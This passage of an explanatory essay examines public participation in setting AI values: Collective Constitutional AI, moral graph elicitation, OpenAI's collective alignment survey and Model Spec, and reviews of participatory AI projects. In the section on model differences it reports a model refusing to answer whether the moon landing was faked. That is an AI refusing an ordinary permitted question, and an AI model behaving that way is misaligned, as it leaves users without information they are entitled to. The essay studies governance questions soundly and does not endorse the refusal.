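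5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same.
7. They compared the two models using standard tests and human raters.

In step 6, a model writes pairs of responses to prompts that invite harmful answers. A model then picks the response in each pair that better fits a principle from the constitution. The final model learns how to answer from many such choices.

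The researchers had to make choices that affected whose values counted. They screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the screen may have excluded a large part of the population. The survey company's tools also didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race.

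Moderation also required judgment. The team removed the suggestion "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails could report a crime, so a developer who received the same suggestion today would have to consider it.

### Agreement across groups

The researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus because, with a plain vote count, a large group could have outvoted a small one on every statement. Software sorts participants into groups whose members vote alike, estimates the probability that a random member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies these probabilities. The usual estimate is (1 + agreements) / (2 + votes), which prevents a statement with only three votes from scoring 0 or 1.

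Suppose 100 people form a group of 90 and a group of 10, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Total who agree | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 85 | 2 | 87 | 86/92 × 3/12 = 0.23 |
| Statement B | 60 | 7 | 67 | 61/92 × 8/12 = 0.44 |

Statement B scores higher although 20 fewer people agree with it, because most of the small group rejects statement A.

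In the experiment, the software found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and the 95 ideas came from statements that scored at least 0.723. The score multiplies the two groups' probabilities of agreement, and neither can be more than 1, so at least about 72% of each group must have agreed with each of these statements. If the two groups agreed equally, about 85% of each did. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates how much it protects the smaller group.

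But the measure protects a minority only if the software puts its members in a group of their own. Suppose that 5% of participants rely on a chatbot because of a disability, and all of them disagree with a statement that everyone else agrees with. If they are spread evenly across the two groups, 95% of each group agrees and the statement scores about 0.90. Benefit claimants would have the same problem in a consultation on fraud checks, because they needn't vote alike on other statements.

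Participants mostly agreed with each other. Huang and colleagues measure how divisive a statement is as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and the rest passed. Americans may want much the same from a chatbot, or most of the statements may just have been hard to disagree with.

### What changed in the model

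About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
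| Helpfulness, as a chess-style rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as a chess-style rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. A gap of 22 points means they would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant and describe the two models as equivalent overall. They label the row "harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness in the text. If it measures harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution did very slightly better.

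The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when the text doesn't contain the answer to a question. The improvement was comparatively large for disability.

The models differed only in their constitutions, but this doesn't show that the public's values reduced the bias. The researchers had merged duplicate ideas in the public's constitution, whereas Anthropic's was repetitive and used the word "harmless" six times. Tidier editing or a more positive style might have reduced the bias instead. The researchers could have tested this by editing Anthropic's constitution in the same way and training a third model on it.

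The models also behaved differently in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. On political questions, however, the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's request for an impartial chatbot. Its answers therefore matched the views of every American political group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

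*Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the public model's equal or better performance as a sign that alignment could become more democratic. That result makes it harder for a company to argue that listening to the public would ruin its product. But performance has little to do with who is entitled to choose the principles. The public would have had just as good a claim to a say if its model had scored a few points lower.

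The experiment also did not measure whether the model followed its constitution. The researchers trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts, so a principle about accessibility may rarely have affected which response was chosen. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Many of the public's principles were general, and *C3AI* cites earlier work in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, but specific ones were better at steering the details of its behavior.

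### Voting without replying

Huang and colleagues call Polis a platform for online deliberation, and describe tools like it as an attempt to combine fair vote-counting with the strengths of discussion. Participants see ideas they might not have thought of, but they can't reply to a statement, ask its author what it means or find out why others voted against it. Their participation therefore doesn't meet the definition of deliberation used here.

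One statement that the researchers supplied asked the AI to defend free speech and avoid censoring anything, even material that might offend or do harm. Another of their statements said it shouldn't say racist or sexist things. Someone could agree with both without deciding what the model should do when a novelist asks for a racist character's dialogue. In a discussion, somebody would probably have raised such a case. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they put each principle into the constitution independently and left the trade-offs to the model, so the public didn't settle the questions on which people were most likely to disagree.

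Meta has come closer to deliberation. With Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it has run "community forums" in which people read briefing material, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the same survey before and after. In 2022 more than 6,000 people from 32 countries took part in a forum on bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Most accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations, as long as users knew.

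These forums show that a company can hold real discussions with thousands of people in several languages. Unlike Polis, they gave participants reasons and replies, but they gave them less influence over a finished model. Huang's team turned the public's statements directly into training material, while Meta chose the questions, asked for views, and kept the decision.

### Asking which value is wiser

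In 2023 OpenAI gave grants of $100,000 each to the ten teams whose work Moats and Ganguly later reviewed. OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments weren't meant to be binding. One grant went to the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit whose researchers Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman thought that voting on statements collected the wrong kind of information.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* lists comments that counted as shared values in the Polis exercise, including "The AI should be fun", "The AI should not give advice" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Some of these are policies and others are vague hopes. Two people who vote for the last one may want opposite things.

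The paper uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's narrower definition of values as criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want one that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

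The team's method, moral graph elicitation, starts from a specific request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who says she is considering an abortion and asks what to do. A chatbot interviews each participant about what a good reply should pay attention to and writes up the answer as a "values card". One card might describe helping her make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and another might describe helping her find people with more experience of life.

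Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for that request. A "moral graph" records each judgment as a link from one card to the one judged wiser. Participants don't have to say whether abortion is right, and people on both sides of that question might agree that a reply should help the user talk to someone she trusts.

The researchers tried the method with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other participants didn't judge their value the wisest. On the request about abortion, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although the researchers gave those women no extra weight.

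This is an attractive answer to the question of how much affected people's views should count. *WeBuildAI* had to give each group of participants a share of the vote, whereas here experience counts if other people recognise the wisdom in it. But if most participants share a prejudice about the people affected, they will judge the prejudiced value wiser than the one drawn from experience.

The graph may also have no wisest value. Majorities could judge value B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, just as majority preferences among three election candidates can form a cycle. Somebody would then have to choose a rule for breaking the cycle.

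The 89% of participants who called the result fair come closest to showing losers' consent over a chatbot's values, but this is weak evidence. They had all been through the process, and many had found it personally clarifying, so outsiders might respond differently. Participants who lost also wouldn't get worse answers from a chatbot as a result, because the researchers left training a model on the graph for later work.

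Klingefjord and colleagues say the method isn't the best choice when a situation is fundamentally about one side winning power over another. It might help a chatbot advise a worried parent, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the chatbot should write attack adverts, because the candidate under attack loses out whichever value people find wisest.

### OpenAI's survey of specific answers

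OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports pilot studies with about 1,000 people that led to some changes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort to turn public opinion into amendments.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and gave reasons. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. They didn't read the Model Spec. Ranking responses avoids the vagueness of principles, because a person who ranks four replies about abortion has to choose between specific answers.

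OpenAI compared the rankings with its rules by having a language model read the Model Spec and rank the same responses. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, though OpenAI doesn't say exactly what counts as agreement. If the figure refers to pairs of responses, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, and someone who agreed 80% of the time would order about one of the six pairs in each ranking differently from the model.

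OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences before it was given the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec. If people still agreed with its rankings, for example, 78% of the time, the 80% figure would be very weak evidence of whether they agree with OpenAI's rules.

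Researchers then looked for changes to the rules that would reduce the remaining disagreement. In one version, an AI model proposed amendments and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a person read the responses and drafted amendments, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The person noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. The researchers did not ask the participants whether either set of amendments reflected what they had meant.

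*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later published the roughly 15,000 criteria that participants had written and rated for 986 requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Some participants wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold. The researchers also produced a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request. For the manager's request, the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only adverts, so the shorter version no longer shows the dispute about moral objection.

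Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they published the full version so that people could study the disagreements. But combining the criteria into a score requires further choices. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating (out of 10) multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average therefore has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion rated 10 by only the person who wrote it.

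That person's criterion can count as much as the 16 people's because nobody else saw it. Participants rated the researchers' criteria and could add their own, but they couldn't read the ones others added. The study asked participants for more reasons than Polis did, and OpenAI published those reasons, but participants couldn't answer each other.

### Which changes OpenAI made

OpenAI reviewed the proposed amendments internally. It adopted some, deferred some and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give the same three examples.

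| Subject | Decision | What the change did, or why OpenAI held back |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The rule now allows it whatever the topic, politician or party, if it doesn't exploit a particular group's characteristics |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Needs more research and safeguards |

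The change about political content clarified a rule that OpenAI already had. Many participants also wanted tailored political content and erotica, but OpenAI followed its own judgment on both. The Belgian experiment suggests that outsiders who heard about this might think less of how OpenAI made its decisions than if it had consulted no one, although OpenAI never promised to follow the participants' views.

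OpenAI had a good reason to hold back on tailored political content. The participants compared possible responses to a single user's request and were not asked to think about the thousands of voters who could receive messages written to exploit what a campaign knows about them. OpenAI makes the same point about erotica, which people judged without considering children's safety or emotional dependence.

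But OpenAI designed the study, and a company that asks people for quick judgments can later dismiss them as too quick. If a group had spent several days discussing political persuasion, heard from campaigners and from people who had been targeted, and still wanted tailored content, OpenAI would have found it harder to overrule them. OpenAI lists more context and more time for deliberation among the improvements needed, and doubts whether a largely automated process is legitimate enough.

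The public's influence also depends on the kind of rule. The Model Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change a rule the higher it stands in this hierarchy. That makes sense as a precaution against catastrophic misuse, but it also means public input has the least influence where individuals have no other way to get what they want. Someone who dislikes the default tone can ask for a different one, but a chemistry teacher who keeps running into a hard rule can't override it.

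### Who writes the rules now

As of late 2026, the public can comment on both companies' rules, but company staff write and approve them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change and that a broad group from across the company approves the final version. Dozens of employees have written parts of the Model Spec. OpenAI says many changes have come from public feedback, which it collects through forms, published criticism and exercises such as the 2025 survey.

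OpenAI says its staff can often reach real consensus, especially when they write down a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. Manin would call this deliberation. The staff can refine a proposal, hear from lawyers and safety researchers, and change their minds, whereas the survey's participants ranked finished responses alone. OpenAI's experience is therefore a decent argument for giving the public the same opportunity.

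Collective Constitutional AI had a small direct effect at Anthropic. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one of the public's principles, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it replaced the whole list of principles with a document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, which it introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The document is 84 pages long, according to Sibarium's *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (2026). At that length, it has no obvious place to insert a sentence that won a vote on Polis.

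Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond", as well as several Claude models. There is no sign that a representative sample of the public voted on it or that any outside group had to approve it. The models' contribution makes the process partly circular, because those models had learned their values from Anthropic's earlier rules.

Anthropic has since talked with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and scholars, and promises to include a broader range of people later (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). According to a summary by xskill, Anthropic expects the talks to influence the constitution and the behavior it tests for. Religious scholars may notice things that a random sample would miss, and people in their traditions have long thought about moral education. But nobody chose the participants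 to represent the people who use Claude, and many believers disagree with their own clergy.

The two companies also write for different readers. OpenAI says the Model Spec is mainly for people and should bring disagreements into the open instead of hiding them behind pleasant language. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. If officials owe people reasons they can follow, as Gutmann and Thompson argue, OpenAI's approach is better by that standard. Anthropic gives more of its reasons, but a public panel would need help to follow them.

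OpenAI has also published tests that check its models against as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. This partly addresses a problem with Collective Constitutional AI, where nobody could tell whether the model followed the public's principles. An outsider who learns that a rule changed because of the survey can at least look for evidence that the models' behavior changed too. However, the Model Spec covers only the model, not the whole product, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow it.

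### Who should write them

In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution but speaks here only for himself, defends publishing such documents. He argues that publication lets people see what a company is trying to do, tell intended behavior from mistakes, object, and choose a different AI if they dislike what they read. He would like people to have many different constitutions to choose from.

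Carlsmith also thinks that writing a constitution forces a company to consider a model's whole character and notice where its commitments conflict. This is a reason not to assemble one from popular statements, since Huang's team selected each statement separately and nobody checked whether the 95 ideas fitted together. The public could still have control if a panel approved or rejected a coherent draft written by professionals, much as legislators vote on bills that lawyers draft.

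OpenAI's answer is partly to impose fewer values. It doesn't want models to choose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. Instead it sets a few hard rules and lets users change most of the rest, which reduces the number of decisions it has to justify. But OpenAI also describes defaults as powerful, presumably because most people never change them, and a permissive rule is still a decision about the people it affects.

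Governments could take the decision away from companies. Gilad Abiri proposes that the law require or encourage developers to train their models on public constitutions. In the United States, that might be unconstitutional. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such documents raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They note that the federal government has nevertheless shown intense interest in models' values through executive orders and rules about which AI products it will buy.

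An elected government has a better claim to act for the public than a company does. But people who voted for a president didn't deliberate about how a chatbot should discuss race or religion, and the next president may want the opposite. A government that can dictate what chatbots say about politics could also use them to stay in power. A citizens' assembly that reported to the legislature would avoid some of these problems, though a law that enforced its conclusions might face the same constitutional objection. Companies could adopt the conclusions voluntarily without raising that objection, and a company that wants public authority for its rules can promise in advance to follow what the assembly concludes.

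Some critics think the companies ask the public about the wrong decision. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a news report by saying that his essays constantly stressed the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) answered that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that or would vote for it.

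Lovely can't know how people would vote on whether a company should build a model, but is right that none of these exercises let them vote on it. Participants could say which of four responses was best or which principles a model should follow, but not that the company should wait or not build the model at all. Good answers to the questions they were asked would still be worth having, because people already use the models every day. But a company that reports 80% agreement with its rules can't assume that those people support what it is building.

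## Interviews and reviews: how much influence participants get

The people who ranked answers for OpenAI had no say in which rule changes the company adopted. Researchers who have studied dozens of AI projects in companies, universities and public bodies find that organisers usually ask participants what they think and then make the decisions themselves.

### A ladder of influence

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about American city planning, described participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), which Arnstein called tokenism, people may listen and speak but can't make anyone act on what they say. People share in decisions or make them only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control). *Power to the People?*,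 by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, quotes Arnstein's warning that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

One project from New Zealand belongs near the top of the ladder. In 2018 Māori speakers recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. According to *Power to the People?*, they withheld the recordings from companies and insisted that any technology made with them must be built by Māori and directly benefit Māori people. That amounts to citizen control, at least over the data, and it seems right because the tools would mostly affect people who speak the language. But giving participants more power doesn't always make the result more legitimate. A fraud model affects taxpayers as well as claimants, so giving claimants control would leave out other people with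 a stake.

A project's place on Arnstein's ladder of participation depends on who makes the final decision, whatever the method. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) places the methods themselves on the ladder, with citizens' juries under citizen power and surveys under non-participation. But however well a jury deliberates, it is only consultation if the welfare office can ignore its advice. A binding referendum is a kind of survey, yet it gives participants power because the government has to obey the result.

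### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. They coded why each project involved people, what those people could influence, who took part and how. On each point they distinguished four levels of influence, illustrated here with the welfare office.

| Level | What it might mean for the welfare office |
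|---|---|
| Consult | The office surveys claimants about two cut-offs |
| Include | A jury discusses the two cut-offs |
| Collaborate | The jury draws up options of its own, such as paying advances during an investigation |
| Own | Claimants run the process and decide the outcome, including whether to have a model |

Most of the projects only consulted people.

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
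|---|---|
| Participants influenced the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Organisers asked for preferences or values, for example in interviews or role play | 68 |
| Organisers worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants had input into the model itself, such as its features or cut-offs | 8 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
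| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of how the team chose its papers. Each had to describe the design of an AI system, so if participants had talked the organisers out of using AI, there would probably have been no paper to include. The 80 out of 80 for user interfaces may also be partly due to search terms such as "co-design", which are common in research on how people use computers. Neither the selection rule nor the search terms explain why only one project in ten let participants influence choices such as a cut-off.

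### Users first, everyone else later

The people who take part are often not those with the most at stake. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects and found that organisers mostly recruited people who would use the system or who supplied and labelled its data. In the welfare office, the users would be caseworkers, not claimants.

In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report similar accounts from 18 "participation brokers", who recruit participants and turn their contributions into something a model can use. Ten worked in universities, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. The brokers found it hard to involve people who are affected by a system but don't operate it. One said medicine was "nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development", and another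 doubted whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included.

Brokers also had to fit people's contributions into data formats. Some participants wanted to talk about their problems and grew frustrated when the conversation narrowed to the labels a classifier needed. For example, a claimant might explain why she moved house twice in a month, but the form has room only for "fraud" or "not fraud". *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of three public institutions, looks for a similar loss in government, where testimony has to fit administrative categories.

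In some projects in Africa, Asia and Latin America, brokers let participants test a finished model and decide whether it was ready to use. That is close to the veto missing from the 80 papers. But Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for successful collaborations, so their interviews show that such influence is possible, not that it is common.

### Why organisers keep the decisions

Delgado's team interviewed 12 people who had worked on the projects in its review, seven of them academics. Most had wanted to share more power with participants than they did. They blamed short deadlines, a lack of money and employers who had already decided to use AI. One argued that full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision, which would leave them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, because there are many options between a single workshop and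 a full-time job.

Many projects used stand-ins instead. Teachers played children, actors played patients, and technology workers spoke for people from similar backgrounds. Other projects, such as *WeBuildAI*, trained a model to vote on each participant's behalf. Such a model can become outdated when participants change their minds. One interviewee, who had worked on allocating resources, said many participants finished with priorities very different from the ones they started with. A model trained on their first answers would have kept voting for opinions they no longer held.

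Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. They conclude that participation in these companies was piecemeal, gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect. It cost too much, no team was clearly responsible for it, and nobody gained by publishing the results. An interviewee at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The story is damning, but it comes from the person who supplied most of the paper's harshest quotations. The interviews also predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's public-input exercises.

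### Participation-washing

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to hide exploitation or to justify what they had already planned. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. For example, people who solve picture puzzles to prove they are human do work that can train image classifiers, usually without pay and often without knowing it. Consultation is brief and leaves the organisers in charge. Participation as justice means a long partnership that tries to change whatever causes harm.

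Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask participants for consent, let them opt out and pay them for their work. They also argue that consultation should suit its setting, and that nobody should claim to be pursuing justice without a genuine long-term commitment. They doubt that companies can make such a commitment, because companies earn more from a product the further it spreads beyond the people who helped to design it.

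Participation-washing is dangerous because it raises perceived legitimacy without giving people a better reason to accept the decision. The practice is older than computing. *Power to the People?* describes how British administrators in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial orders look participatory.

The charge of participation-washing is easy to make against any exercise with limited influence, so it should depend on whether the organizers misrepresent that influence. If the welfare office says openly that its survey of claimants is advisory, it gives them little power but doesn't mislead anyone. The office would be participation-washing if it later cited the survey as proof that claimants consented to the model.

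Birhane and colleagues suggest judging participation by four things, which they offer as considerations and not as a pass mark:

- Reciprocity, or whether participants get a fair return.
- Empowerment, or how far they can shape the project.
- Reflexivity, or whether the process leaves room for criticism and for organisers to question their own assumptions.
- Duration, or how long the involvement lasts.

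Participants can have a great deal of power within a project but little control over how others use its results. More than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to build machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas and moved freely between roles. But companies could take the shared data and build products that did nothing for the volunteers, and the volunteers' control over their meetings would not have prevented it.

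### Whether a little influence is better than none

Several of Delgado's interviewees defended limited participation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours but argued that this was "better than nothing". Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* adds that public input can lead to concrete improvements or stop a project that the community doesn't want.

This argument is good, within limits. Suppose the welfare office spends two hours with ten claimants and learns that its model counts a new bank account as a sign of fraud, though many honest people open one after leaving a partner. The office removes that input, and the number of honest people it investigates falls from 25 to 18 without any more frauds going undetected. The workshop was worthwhile because it spared seven honest people an investigation, even though it gave the claimants little influence.

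The other 18 now face a better model, which gives them slightly more reason to accept its results. But the workshop didn't ask anyone whether 18 was acceptable, and the ten claimants had no authority to answer for the rest. In Scharpf's terms, the workshop added output legitimacy but hardly any input legitimacy. The improvement strengthens the office's case for using the model if the office already had lawful authority to check claims. But a company that had no right to make a decision doesn't gain that right by holding a workshop and then deciding well.

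Delgado and colleagues reply that limited participation may also exploit people, strengthen those who are already powerful or crowd out something better. An office that has held a workshop can tell councillors that it has already consulted claimants and doesn't need a jury. So whether two hours of participation is better than none depends partly on what the organisers would otherwise have done.

The argument from better systems also assumes somebody uses them. Kim's team interviewed five researchers, and three said tools they had built for non-profit partners were no longer in use after the handover. Some partners still gained funding, better data collection or a better understanding of AI, but these benefits aren't evidence that participation produced a better model in practice.

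### Models built for every purpose

Participation is harder when a model isn't built for a particular use. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue that general-purpose models, which other organisations adapt for their own uses, have a "participatory ceiling". The companies that own them have little reason to share control. People also contribute most when they know the setting. A teacher can foresee what might go wrong with an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has no special knowledge of whether a general-purpose model should put respect before clarity.

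Suresh and colleagues applied Delgado's levels to several ways of collecting opinions about these models. Asking people to rate pairs of answers counts only as consulting them. Exercises like Collective Constitutional AI do better on who takes part but still rank low on what participants can change, because participants don't decide which data a company uses or whether it releases the model.

The paper proposes adding two layers above the general model, or "foundation". Bodies such as patient groups or unions would run a "subfloor" of shared data, tests and rules for a field such as health care. The "surface" would be a particular tool used in one place, and people there could refuse it.

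The middle layer can detect errors that a single organization might miss. Suppose a tool that transcribes medical appointments makes a serious error with 10% of patients who have a certain accent. A clinic with 20 such patients would see two errors on average, but it has a 12% chance of seeing none (0.9²⁰). Fifty such clinics that pooled their records would see about 100 errors and would almost certainly notice the pattern. Patient groups could then insist on a correction, and each clinic could still decide not to record appointments.

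The paper's case studies are hypothetical, and the layers leave some gaps. An adapted model inherits biases from the one beneath it. Somebody would have to decide which groups speak for patients, and this raises the problem of mandate again. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home bypasses both the clinic and the patient groups. The proposal suits tools that institutions choose for other people, including fraud models, better than chatbots that people use directly.

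### Trust that a system deserves

Organisers often hope that participation will make people trust a system. That trust is warranted if the system deserves it and people have evidence that it does, but not if they trust it merely because someone told them that people like them took part. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 projects to work out how sharing development tasks might affect both trust and trustworthiness.

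Suppose claimants help check the welfare model's training data and discover that the label "fraud" means only that staff refused a payment. They may trust the model less, with good reason. If the office then corrects the doubtful labels, the model deserves more trust than before. Outsiders who know only that claimants were involved might trust the corrected and uncorrected versions equally.

Magana Arango and Shilton set out what participants could learn and what developers could improve at most stages, from choosing a problem to auditing the result. Their account is plausible, but they didn't measure anyone's trust before and after participation, and they call the link between participation and trustworthiness unproven. They expect participants' trust to spread to the wider public only indirectly, so participation is an inefficient way to win public confidence. Making the system more trustworthy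 is a better reason to involve participants in developing it.

People also need to know who is responsible for a system after its launch. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) starts with a tool's entry in a public register of algorithms and brings in people affected directly and indirectly to map the tool and how it is overseen. A claimant who took part could find out whether anyone has the power to switch a model off, which she couldn't learn by commenting on its interface.

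### The people nobody interviewed

These studies depend heavily on accounts from the people who ran the projects. Delgado's team, Kim's team, and Cooper and Zafiroglu approached a total of 67 people for interviews and spoke to 35, all of them organisers or researchers. Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge that they know about participants' experiences only from the brokers' accounts.

The reviews also overlap, so when several of them find little sharing of power, that is weaker evidence than the same finding from independent samples. Kim and colleagues took some of their projects from earlier reviews, including Delgado's, and *WeBuildAI* appears in both their collection and Magana Arango and Shilton's. Both teams stopped searching when they no longer found new kinds of project, so their percentages don't show how common each kind is.

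People who refuse to take part are the hardest to study. One of Kim's interviewees described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a collaboration. Some of the non-profits were probably busy, but another interviewee thought refusals could reflect distrust of researchers and their universities. Suppose the welfare office invites 100 claimants to a workshop, 20 come, and 15 of those approve of the model. An organiser could truthfully report 75% approval, but if 60 of the 80 who stayed away wanted no model at all, at most 35 of the 100 approve.

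A population survey can reach some of these people. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) asked nearly 1,500 people in and around Pittsburgh about algorithms in public services and weighted their answers to match the county's population. But it recruited them through a university research registry, so it probably missed people who avoid researchers. Yu-Ru Lin and Beth Schwanke, who worked on the survey, later contributed to *From Margins to the Table* (Eslami, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which charts the potential for the public to help govern algorithmic decisions. Helping to govern a system matters especially to people the designers never invited, because it gives them another chance to object.

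Sloane and colleagues propose a shared database of failed participation. Funders could go further and require organisers to register each project before it starts, stating whom they will invite and what those people can change. Organisers would also have to ask anyone who declines or drops out why. If claimants then persuaded an office not to build a model, the decision would be recorded alongside the projects that went ahead.
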